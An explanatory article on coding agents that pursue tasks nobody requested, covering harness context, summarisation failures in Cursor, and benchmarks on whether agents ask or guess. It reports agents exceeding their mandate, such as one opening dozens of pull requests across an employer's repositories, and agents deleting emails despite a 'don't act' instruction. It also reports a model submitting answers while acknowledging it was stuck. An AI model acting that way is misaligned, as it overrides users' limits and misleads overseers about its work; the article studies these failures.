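# Hallucinated task generation in coding agents

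## What is an invented task, and how does a coding agent receive its real one?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and writing files and running commands. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. The user gives the agent a directive, which may be several pages of requirements or the single word "continue", and the agent works on it with little or no supervision. An invented task, also called a hallucinated task, is one the agent pursues although no user message, file or tool result contained a request for it. In a 2026 report titled *Agent hallucinated unrelated trading bot project (created files outside requested scope)*, one developer wrote that an agent had created files for a stock-trading bot after receiving a long request for an animation engine.

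Whether a case like that is an invented task depends on what text the model received, which can differ a lot from what the user saw on screen.

### One request, from the keyboard to the model and back

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) divides a coding agent into a language model and a harness. The model is a trained network that takes in text, returns text and "never acts on its own". The harness is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores the conversation. The model's context is all the text it receives at one step.

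*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through OpenAI's harness. The user types a sentence asking for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness puts four items before this sentence: a description of the permissions that apply, any instructions from the user's settings, project instructions gathered from several other places, and the current folder. OpenAI's server then adds a system message, the tool definitions and a set of general instructions in front of all five items, and converts everything into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

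The model then continues the text one token at a time. In Bolin's example, it produces a short piece of reasoning followed by a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the context and sends everything back. The model then predicts again, this time with the README in its input. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, in this case reporting that it has added the diagram. The harness then returns control to the user. If the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, the harness sends the entire conversation again with the complaint at the end.

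*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as two nested loops. The outer loop waits for user messages, and the inner loop alternates between model calls and tool runs, sometimes dozens of times for a single message. The paper also reports this core design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents, so the Codex example is fairly representative.

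The detail that matters most here is that the harness sends everything again. Codex keeps its requests stateless, as Bolin explains: each call carries the conversation with it and does not rely on the server to remember the last one. The model therefore has no access to the task except through the context. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, a study of coding agents at Meta, write this as a formula. The agent's next message and action are a draw from

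f( · | trajectory, u₁, uₜ₊₁, m)

where the trajectory is the record of all steps so far, u₁ is the user's first message, uₜ₊₁ is a new message if there is one, and m stands for metadata such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions.

The user's request is only one of the inputs to f, and f returns an output whatever the request contains. A conventional program stops with an error when a required argument is missing, but a language model has no equivalent error. It can ask the user what to do, but that question is only one possible continuation, and the model may instead generate one in which the agent starts building.

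A request can go wrong at several points. It may be vague from the start. It may be missing, as one user concluded in the Google forum thread *Major hallucination?*, where a cancelled prompt had apparently dropped out of the conversation and left only the word "continue". Other text may have replaced it. In *Agent bleed with someone else's codebase?*, Cursor's staff attributed the problem to a summary of an unrelated web application that had entered users' conversations. Or the request may be intact in the context while the model works on something else. These failures look the same to the user, who sees only that the agent is working on the wrong project.

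### What else stands in the context

The **system prompt** is a fixed block of instructions at the start of every model call, normally written by the developers of the harness. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Codex's system prompt is several hundred lines long and covers topics such as planning and how to edit files. A one-word directive is therefore a tiny fraction of the text the model receives.

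**Role markers** are special tokens that label each stretch of text with its supposed source. OpenAI's (2025) format for its gpt-oss models has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and their order determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that other model families mark the same roles with different tokens. The label doesn't prove who wrote the text. For example, Codex puts its own note about the current folder under the user's role.

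**Context summarisation**, which vendors usually call compaction, keeps a conversation within the limit on how much text a model can take in. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness typically has the model summarise it, then continues from the summary alone. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a session that begins with a request to fix an error in a file called main.py. After three rounds, a long test report pushes the session over the threshold. The summary may then preserve the decision about the fix, the details of the failed test, or the user's original goal, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve all three. The model no longer receives anything the summary omits, even if the full transcript is still on disk. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that its summaries keep their requests but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

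A **subagent** is a second agent that the first one starts for a side task. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent in Claude Code usually can't see the conversation so far and works from a delegation message that the main model writes. The subagent's real task is therefore already a paraphrase. When the subagent reports back, the harness adds a backslash to any line that begins with "Human:" or "Assistant:" so that the main model doesn't mistake the line for part of the conversation.

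### What a prior is

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text and code, which Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes as "a variety of data". In post-training, developers use examples, feedback and scored exercises to train the model to follow instructions and use tools. In both stages, the model learns what people tend to ask for and what usually comes next.

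A task's prior is its probability under the model before the details of the present request are taken into account. A to-do list application presumably has a high prior, since it is a common exercise in programming courses, while a converter for the tide tables of one Norwegian harbour has a very low one. This difference normally does no harm, because a request that mentions tide tables makes a to-do list improbable. If the context contains little more than "continue", the prior has much more influence on which task the model takes up.

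Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) remark in *MIRAGE-Bench*, a test of hallucination in agents, that post-training can make this problem worse by encouraging a model to rely on prior knowledge over the text it is given.

### Drawing the line around invented tasks

Researchers already have broader concepts that include invented tasks without singling them out. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the people responsible for a program want from the requirements on record. Under its definition, an agent hallucinates when it acts as if the record contained a requirement that those people's wishes don't support, or when it makes false assumptions about the environment. The paper's example of the first kind is a data store that discards entries older than thirty days, though nobody asked for that. The agent works from a fabricated version of the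 requirements, while the written ones stay the same.

An invented task is a larger case of the same failure, since the agent fabricates the whole assignment and not just one clause of it. But intent, I, is hard to use as a standard. Krentsel and colleagues themselves point out that it has no authoritative recorded form, and people often discover what they want only when they see a result. A definition based on user messages, files and tool results is cruder, but someone with a complete log can check it.

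Zhang and colleagues describe a similar category, task instruction unfaithfulness, which includes pursuing irrelevant goals but also ordinary breaches of a constraint. They also distinguish hallucinated actions, which rest on fabricated or misperceived context, from actions that are merely wrong, and they list history lost through a limited context window as one cause of the latter. On that view, an agent that builds a trading bot after its request has dropped out of the context might not be hallucinating. Its task would still count as invented, because the definition of an invented task doesn't depend on the cause.

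A summary is part of the context, but the model usually wrote it. If a project first appears in a summary, and no user, file or tool result ever mentioned it, the task is still invented, because the invention happened when the summary was written.

Users describe at least five different events in much the same words. The examples in this table are made up.

| Event | Example | What a complete log would contain |
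|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of an ambiguous request | Told to "clean up the tests", the agent deletes the slow ones; the user wanted tidier formatting. | A request that supports both readings |
| Scope overrun | Told to fix a date bug, the agent fixes it and also replaces the database. | The request, the finished fix and the extra work |
| Invented task | Told to fix a date bug, the agent builds a recipe website. | No user message, file or tool result that asks for a recipe website |
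| Invented user message | After the fix, the agent writes "Great, now publish it" as if the user had said so, and publishes. | An instruction that the model generated and the user never sent |
| Material leaked from another session | The agent starts on invoicing software that a different customer is describing elsewhere. | Text that matches a real session of somebody else's |

The categories can overlap. An agent that makes up a user message and then obeys it is also pursuing an invented task, but the made-up message is a separate event with its own record in the log.

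Scope overrun is the most researched category and the easiest to confuse with invention. *SNARE* (2026) gives the clearest criterion, which is that the agent completes the stated task and also performs unauthorised actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) covers actions such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting configuration the user never mentioned. In both papers, the agent works on a real request. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) likewise reserves the word "overeagerness" for an agent that goes beyond its mandate while still trying to serve the user's goals. Its scoring instructions allow side-work that the fix strictly needs, such as adding a missing import. They penalise adding unrequested features and choosing between materially different readings of a request without telling the user, so a single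 score covers the first two rows of the table. The top of the ten-point scale describes an agent that pursues its own plan in defiance of instructions. This is closer to an invented task, but the agent has still received real instructions.

Nanda and colleagues classified tens of thousands of sessions at Meta. Their categories include failing to follow instructions and making unrequested changes, but not inventing a task. An agent that built a trading bot instead of the animation engine it was asked for would fit either category, so neither count is a good measure of how often agents invent tasks.

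Users on forums use even looser terms. One Cursor user called the problem "contamination" in *Data contamination in Cursor conversations*, and another called it "bleed". Both words suggest that somebody else's data got in. The developer with the trading bot suspected either hallucination or a context-routing failure and said it felt like being hacked; Cursor's staff replied that the model had made the project up. In *Agents doing weird things since Mon-Tues 9-10th?*, staff linked an agent's habit of "making up new goals" to context lost in summarisation. Agents add to the confusion when users ask them for an explanation. In *Agent response for user input that wasn't mine*, the agent's explanation was a context that had become "crossed with a different session". The loop described above gives a model no information about how a vendor's servers route sessions. The model generated that explanation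 by prediction, as it does all its text, so the explanation is not evidence of a leak.

The same caution applies to "training-data momentum", an informal name for the pull of frequent training patterns on what a model starts and continues. This is a suspected cause that no transcript can show directly. A transcript can show whether the task came from something in the context, provided it includes the text that the harness added out of the user's sight. Claude Code, for example, inserts its own reminders, and Anthropic advises users to consider them as a possible source when the agent follows a rule the users never wrote. Without this check, momentum may be used to explain a task that the agent didn't invent. If the task came from a stray summary of an unrelated project, the agent was following its context, and the thing to investigate is how the summary got there.

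## What does an agent do when the directive is vague?

In February 2026 a user of Google AI Studio, a website that builds apps from written descriptions, chose its "Feeling lucky" option, which filled in a ready-made request for an app that shows the user's logo on product mockups such as mugs and t-shirts. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed during an outage, so the user cancelled, switched to the older Gemini 2.5 and sent only the word "continue". Gemini 2.5 built a viewer for Strava, a service where runners and cyclists record their exercise. The user wrote in *Major hallucination?* that they had never mentioned Strava.

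### What "continue" left open

In the thread's log of the conversation, the project's starter files and dependency list appear under the user's role at 02:37:31 (step 0). A notice that the user had cancelled a request appears at step 2, followed by "continue" at 02:46:19 (step 3). The model then worked through steps 4 to 35. At 03:18:36 (step 38), the user asked when they had requested a Strava viewer. The build therefore took at most about 32 minutes. It may have taken much less, because the log gives the same time for the end of the build as for the user's question.

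The log's serious weakness is that Gemini wrote it. The user had asked for "all metadata related to conversation for debugging", and the model produced ordinary generated text that looks like a harness's log. It may or may not have copied the messages and times correctly from its context. Steps 1, 36 and 37 are missing without explanation. The lost request may have been step 1, but only Google's own records could settle that. In the log, the model also explains that it took "continue" as a request for a demonstration project. This explanation is the least reliable part, for the same reason that an agent's story about a crossed session is not evidence of a leak.

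If the list of messages is right, the model had some starter files, a cancellation notice and one word to work from, plus whatever hidden content the harness added.

"Continue" means roughly "resume what you were doing", so an agent has to find the task in earlier text. The directive is clear if the mockup request is still in the context. Without that request there is nothing to resume, and a person who received the message would probably ask what to continue.

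It also doesn't look like a gap. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from well-specified tasks, compared deleting a detail with replacing it by a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrase could be the harder of the two. It often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas an outright deletion sometimes let them notice that something was missing. Pu and colleagues made this comparison with only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so it's a hint and no more. But "continue" arguably belongs with the vague phrases, since it is grammatical, very common and seems to refer to something. The rest of the context pointed towards building an app, and left open which app. (Why the model settled on an exercise tracker is a question about its training data.)

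### Guessing at the target

One forum case can't show what agents usually do with a vague directive. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* by varying the wording of directives and holding everything else fixed. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of tasks involved in releasing and running software, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Anthropic describes a similar accident from its internal incident log, in which an agent deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared code store) after misinterpreting an instruction.

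The wording varies in three ways. Intent clarity, with four levels, is how plainly the directive states the action. Target certainty, also with four levels, ranges from an object's full and unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several candidates. Blast radius has two levels, a contained development system and a shared production system where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it. Combining these levels gives 32 versions of each of the 69 tasks, or 2,208 prompts. Ji and colleagues wrote the clearest version of each task by hand and derived the other 31 by swapping phrases mechanically.

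In the study, five combinations of harness and model ran in isolated containers, with confirmation prompts switched off. A script compared the state of the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing else. It was a boundary violation if the agent touched a wrong object or did more than the task needed. Since scoring depends only on side effects, an agent can't improve its result by describing its work well.

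| Harness and model | Agent acted | Violations, all runs | Violations, runs with an action | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

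The paper's results show violations in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract reports 55.8–67.8% of runs, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Among those runs, the violation rate was very similar across four of the five combinations. DeepSeek did the most damage overall mainly because it acted much more often.

A missing target did far more harm than a vaguely worded action. When agents acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest reference, while wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Safe successes fell less steeply, from 50.9% to 29.4%, as the requested action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues report from the logs that agents inferred a plausible target from what they could see and went ahead without confirming it. Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs on production systems compared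 with 65.5% on contained ones.

Outright refusal was very rare, at most 2.5% of runs for any combination. Between 4.2% and 25.7% of runs ended with a plan, an analysis or a dry run. Asking a question was a more useful way to stop, and agents did this more often as the target became less certain. They didn't do so consistently as the intent became vaguer. Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level and 63.1% at the third, but only 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but when the intention is vague, it has nothing concrete to ask about. If they're right, "continue" in a nearly empty project is an especially bad case, because there are no candidate tasks to choose between.

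UnderspecBench tests whether agents act on the wrong target or do more than was asked, but not whether they invent projects. Every prompt included a real request, and the container always held the object that the request concerned, so no run resembles an agent building an exercise tracker from one word. Most of the models were small, and a harness with confirmations turned on would have stopped some of these actions. Still, agents in the benchmark and agents that invent projects both tend to fill gaps with something plausible.

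### Whether agents ask

To ask a good question, a model has to notice that something is missing and then ask about it instead of acting. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested mostly the first step. The researchers took 750 short programming problems and had GPT-4o write three ambiguous versions of each, one without the goal, one without certain technical constraints, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. Eleven agents received the resulting 2,250 problems and an instruction encouraging them to seek clarification. In their first reply, the agents' questions covered between 77% and 87% of the points that human annotators considered essential. Results varied more over a longer conversation, in which GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing constraints and CodeLlama-70B only 38.5%.

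So most of these agents could find the right question when told to look for one, but ClarEval's design can't show whether they would have asked unprompted. It does measure the effect of not asking. GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the clarified problems but 8.94% of the ambiguous ones when it had to write code straight away. The drop is this large partly because the reviewers kept only problems that nobody could solve without making assumptions.

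*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) measured how often and when models ask unprompted questions. Three models each ran 100 sessions of office tasks in a simulated company, with some information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sessions repeat only seven underlying tasks, so these rates reflect the tasks as much as the models. The differences between models are still large enough to rule out the general claim that agents don't ask.

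*Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell complete coding instructions from incomplete ones, though conversation with the user improved results by up to 74% over working without it. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five "blockers" (missing details, ambiguous requests and contradictions) in each of 300 software and database tasks. In one database task, the user wants a count of "quick pit stops", but no file defines how fast a quick one is. Many blockers become apparent only after the agent has started exploring the project. A tool called ask_human returns the missing fact if the agent asks about it specifically.

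With all the facts supplied in advance, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to find the gaps and ask, it solved 9.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 67.3% to 2.0%. The database results were better, at 39.3% for Claude and 5.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because software tasks depend on general engineering practice, which the models know well enough to fill gaps with guesses drawn from common patterns, while an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap. However, in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

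These April results are already out of date. On the leaderboard that accompanies the benchmark, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the best scores in early December 2026 were 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 77.33 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT 6 Astra scored 65.32 and GPT 5.3 Codex scored 4.33. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 24% in the April paper and has 38.33 on the leaderboard, but such changes can't account for most of it. Current models are much better at asking for facts they can't find, at least under these favorable conditions, where the system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and instructs it to use the tool.

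### Why agents act when they could ask

Suppose an agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, an answered question would raise its chance of success to *q*, and the question costs the user *c* in time and annoyance, measured on the same scale. The agent should ask when

q − p > c.

Most coding benchmarks have no user to answer an agent's questions. A run that ends with a question scores zero, while a guess scores *p* on average, so guessing scores better on average however small *p* is. Trinh and colleagues also object that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly by luck gets the same score as one that would have asked. They argue that training has the same fault, because developers reward finished tasks and responses that people prefer, and neither signal specifically penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

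The argument is plausible, but it's an inference about training that outsiders mostly can't inspect. Trinh and colleagues tested a different reward by training Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a real blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the run, it received a further reward based on the share of blockers it had found. On 30 held-out tasks, the trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. These results fit the view that models fail to ask because of what developers reward, but they don't show that completion rewards caused the failure in any commercial model.

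The harness also affects how often an agent asks the user questions. In UnderspecBench, Codex-5.1-mini did so roughly three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, on the same tasks. Ji and colleagues conjecture that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, though they didn't test this separately.

Some product instructions go further and tell the agent to act without asking. In *Proceed Without Asking*, a post from July 2026, Milco complained that Claude Code kept going in directions he hadn't approved. When he tried to find out why, the agent quoted a passage from its system prompt: "The user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task." The passage also told the agent to take reversible actions without asking if they followed from the original request, and to stop only for destructive actions or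 real changes of scope.

Milco also searched the installed program file for the phrase "operating autonomously" and reports finding it in two places, so it is very unlikely that the agent made the passage up. He published the search command, so other users can repeat the check. The search doesn't show how many users receive the passage, because the program inserts it only under certain settings. The agent on Milco's work account denied having it.

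Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompts, as *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) points out, so a check of Milco's passage has to rely on copies that outsiders have extracted. The passage doesn't appear in either of two such copies from earlier in 2026. One, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, gives nearly the opposite advice. It states that pausing to confirm has little downside and that the agent should confirm risky actions. The other, *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)*, is closer to Milco's passage. It covers a separate mode of operation and tells an agent that is unsure between two reasonable approaches to "pick one and go". In that mode, the harness can also report whether the user's terminal window is in focus. If it isn't, the agent should assume that the user is away and rely more on its own judgement.

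Both copies are unofficial and predate Milco's post, so they neither confirm nor refute his wording. They do make it credible that Anthropic gives an agent different instructions when a user is present than when it works alone. The problem in Milco's case is that he was present. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how a user can interrupt and redirect the agent at any point.

Such an instruction could discourage questions, but it covers only actions that "follow from the original request", so it doesn't permit an agent to start an unrelated project. It also belongs to a different company's product than the one that built the Strava viewer. An agent with no original request in its context would still have to get a task from somewhere.

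An agent told to keep working toward a loosely worded goal can take actions the user didn't ask for. */goal + Browser Use Box Is Dangerous* (Pana, 2026) is apparently the original source of a story about Codex, though it never mentions Codex and describes the product as Claude Code running on a rented server. Pana gave the agent a goal of roughly getting a product demo to 1,000 views on TikTok, using a command that keeps an agent working until it reaches the goal or the user stops it. He watched it post one video and closed his laptop. By his account, over the next seven and a half hours it opened 48 pull requests (proposals to change a shared code base) across 23 of his employer's repositories, at least one of which went into the paid product. It also rewrote his GitHub profile as an advertisement. When he stopped it, the two videos had 192 plays in total.

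Pana works for the company that sells the server product, and the post is promotional, though it gives pull request numbers and screenshots. If his account is accurate, the agent's changes promoted the demo, as he had asked, so this isn't a case of an invented task. He had left the scope open and given the agent access to everything in the organisation, and the command removed the point at which an agent usually hands back control.

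### The case for acting

An agent that asked about everything would be useless. In *ADEPTS*, a design framework from Meta, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) want agents to clarify "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome", and nearly every coding request meets that condition. They also want agents to learn a user's preferences so that fewer questions are necessary. Pu and colleagues note that questions interrupt the user and hold up the work until an answer arrives, and that too many of them erode trust.

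Requests for permission show how quickly these burdens add up. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes being in the middle of a production release when Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could run a command for reading logs. The developer had already approved that command several times in the same session. Such prompts also lose their value as a check. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of them.

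Anthropic has since moved most of its plans to an "auto mode", in which a separate classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the mode matched or beat manual review on every measure Anthropic tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. This is decent evidence about dangerous commands, although it comes from the vendor, but it has little bearing on invented tasks. A permission check tests whether an action is safe, and writing the files of a Strava viewer into an empty project is safe, so only a question about the goal would have caught the mistake.

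The better argument for acting is that an agent can fill many of the gaps using the project itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added afterwards from the project. In the paper's example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does exactly as it's told will charge customers twice.

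Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the directive covers at most two of five requirements and the agent can discover the rest from code, records or experiments. Eight leading models met between 15.7 and 34.1 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission when told to treat the directive as evidence than when told to follow it literally. An agent that cautiously does only what the directive says can therefore miss requirements it could have discovered. But the same models fully solved 53 to 67 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with every requirement written down. In an audit of 100 failed runs, the most common fault, found in 25 of them, was that the agent made up a rule where the project already documented one. This is similar to inventing a task, but on a smaller scale.

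These results differ from those on HiL-Bench, where guessing nearly always fails, because the two benchmarks contain opposite kinds of gap. Trinh and colleagues removed every trace of the missing facts from the project and rejected any task that agents could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. Liu and colleagues made sure that every missing fact could be found there. Real directives contain both kinds of gap, in proportions that can't be estimated from either benchmark. To handle both well, an agent has to look for the missing facts first and ask the user if it can't find them. In the AI Studio case, looking would not have helped, because the starter files contained no information about what the user wanted.

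When the whole goal is missing, the agent also has to ask early. Gulati and colleagues measured this by supplying the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work, rather than letting the agent decide when to ask. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, the success rate (at least one success in three attempts) was 0.40 with no clarification and 0.80 with the full goal from the start. It was 0.78 when the information arrived 10% of the way through, 0.50 at 30%, and 0.44 at 50%, and by 70% the benefit had gone. In the inequality above, *q* − *p* shrinks from 0.38 at the 10% point to 0.10 at the 30% point, while the effort of answering stays about the same for the user. Missing input data, such as which file to use, remained useful for longer, up to about the halfway point. The samples are small and the tasks aren't software projects, so the exact percentages may not carry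 over. If something similar held for the Strava viewer, the agent needed to ask "Continue with what?" within about the first three of its 32 steps.

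## What happens when the request is lost before the model acts?

If the harness removes a user's request from the context before the model's next step, the agent is in much the same position as the one that received only "continue", however detailed the request was. In the autumn of 2025, several Cursor users reported that their agents had worked normally until the harness summarised the conversation, and had then turned to a small Python project nobody had mentioned.

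In the earliest of these reports, *Unwanted summarization invocation*, the user had asked an agent to fetch a sample of 1,000 dialogs from an outside service and count them. The results overflowed the context during this first request. The harness summarised, and the agent's next thought was that the user wanted a README file. The user named models from three companies and marked the problem as unrelated to the model. *Issue with chat summary when using MCP tools* contains two more README cases from October, one after an agent had read long logs and documentation pages, the other straight after an agent opened a browser. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, which can return a great deal of text at once.)

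On 23 October a user working on a website in Vue, a JavaScript framework, started the thread *Data contamination in Cursor conversations* and pasted in the false summary. The summary described a user who wanted a README for "My Python Project", with instructions for running main.py and test_main.py. It also included the finished README, as if the agent had already written the file. The real project already had a long README, and the user had no Python projects on the computer. Restarting, upgrading and deleting the chat cache didn't help.

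In November, Flask, a Python framework for small web applications, replaced the README. The table lists the reports that include a version number.

| Cursor version | What the user was working on | What the agent turned to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6.27 | Counting dialogs from an outside service | A README |
| 1.7.33 | Reading logs and documentation | A README |
| 1.7.52 | A task that used a browser | A README |
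| 1.7.53 | A Vue website | A README for a Python project |
| 2.0.43 | A Vue project | A Flask app for CSV files (tables stored as plain text) |
| 2.0.47 | Reverse-engineering a Windows program | A Flask app that finds duplicates in CSV files |
| 2.0.54 | Testing a Next.js web app | A Flask app that finds duplicates in CSV files |
| 2.0.64 | A Flutter mobile app | A Flask app that lists programming languages |
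| 2.0.69 | A Next.js website | A Flask API |

In *Agent bleed with someone else's codebase?*, Cursor's staff called this a known critical issue. They counted at least six affected users, on every operating system and with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

There are only nine reports, but the false project seems to have depended on the version, or at least the date, rather than on the user's work or choice of model. The Vue user's experience fits this, since the false project in the same repository later changed from the README to the CSV app. In several cases the summary also came much too early. One user saw the context jump from 15% to 100% full in a single step, and the Flutter user's conversations went off task when the context was only 20–30% full. The Next.js user on version 2.0.54 could apparently trigger the problem at will by giving the agent Cursor's browser tool and telling it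 to keep working on a page until it was right.

### How a false summary becomes an instruction

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) notes that the harness usually sends the summary together with an instruction to continue. The summaries in the Cursor reports open with the heading "Primary Request and Intent". Once the conversation is gone, the text under that heading may be the only account of the task the model receives. If that text is about a README, the instruction to continue becomes an instruction to continue with the README.

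The Flutter user's summary described a Flask application with a single endpoint (an address that returns data) called /languages. According to the summary, the user had "explicitly requested" starting with a file called main.py, and the agent then announced that it was creating main.py. This was a sensible next step given that context, so whatever went wrong happened before the agent acted.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced a milder form of this in an experiment. They told an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to." The model summarised the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before summarisation in any of the 100 sessions, but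 deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. In one session that the paper prints, the summary had also turned "suggest deletions" into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. When the first message after summarisation repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so even a clear message from the user doesn't always undo a bad summary.

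That agent was still working on the right inbox, though. Ordinary summaries tend to keep the task but lose the conditions attached to it. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real sessions between users and coding agents dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as specifications of what to build. In their long benchmark tasks, the agent could also recover much of what a summary had left out by re-reading its own files. So ordinary loss of detail is a poor explanation for a summary that replaces a Vue website with a Python README.

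The instruction to continue can cause trouble even after a good summary. */summarize sends an empty message* reports that Cursor's manual summarise command restarted the agent with an empty message, when the user had wanted it to summarise and stop. One commenter in the thread wrote that models "get confused about the empty query and just start doing random stuff". Staff first replied that the command was working as intended, then later said they would check.

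### One video link, several projects

In March 2026, a Cursor user working on a Next.js website asked the agent for help with caching videos. The user pasted in an error message from the terminal and, as an example, the address of a video of about 15 MB. The agent hung for more than 30 seconds and then answered about a different project. The user checked Cursor's files on their computer and found the prompt full of binary data from the video. Cursor staff agreed after seeing a screenshot, and concluded that the data had overflowed the context.

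The user tried again several times and kept getting different projects. *!Reproducable!* lists five, each with the ID of the request that produced it. Four came from Claude Opus 4.6: a workflow for automatically testing Go code, a user-search endpoint for a Flask application, a to-do list app in Node.js, and a like and dislike feature for a Flask blog. The fifth, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a Flask API with JWT login, which identifies users by signed tokens. In the saved file, staff also found a reply about daily digests and the search software OpenSearch, which reads more like part of a working product than an exercise. None of these projects were on the user's computer.

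The input stayed roughly the same while the output changed. A fixed piece of text in the harness, or a single stored summary, should have produced the same project every time. A language model that makes up a project will often make up a different one on the next attempt, because the harness normally has it choose each token partly at random. The user noticed that most of the projects looked like examples from training data, but that is a separate question from how the request was lost.

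This test has obvious gaps. The user learned what each project was by having the agent summarise it with what they called a "hacky prompt", and some of the details may have first appeared in those summaries. They don't report how many attempts they made or how many went normally. The problem didn't occur with a different video, or when the user copied the text of the prompt into a new chat without pasting the link and attaching the error again. The user suspected that the video's size was the cause but had tried few other videos. One run on Sonnet is too few to compare models. Staff received the request IDs they asked for but posted no findings from the logs.

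A user had described something similar in December 2025, in *Cursor processing someone else's context*. Their request was about accounts on Google's cloud service, but when they stopped and retried it several times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they got answers on various topics in several languages. The problem stopped when they switched to Opus. The user's report doesn't mention summarisation, and staff never gave a diagnosis.

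### Where did the false summaries come from?

The summariser may have received little or none of the conversation and written a summary anyway. If a single tool result is larger than the summarising model's context limit, the harness has to cut something before it can ask for a summary, and a crude cut could remove the user's request. This mechanism is a guess, since nobody outside Cursor has published the code involved, but it fits the circumstances. The trouble often followed a large tool result or pasted file, and in the dialog-counting case it came during the first request. Staff explained there that if summarisation happens on the first message, the agent "would not have enough info in context" to respond properly. In the October README thread, they wrote that summarisation "loses chat context and defaults to README".

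In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested a situation comparable to asking a model to describe a conversation it hadn't received. He gave thirteen models a social media post with its number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked what people were saying. When answering in free prose, GPT-5.5 made up an answer in 2% of trials. When filling in a form with required fields, GPT-5.5 and nine other models did so in every trial. Cursor's summary template, with its numbered headings, resembles such a form.

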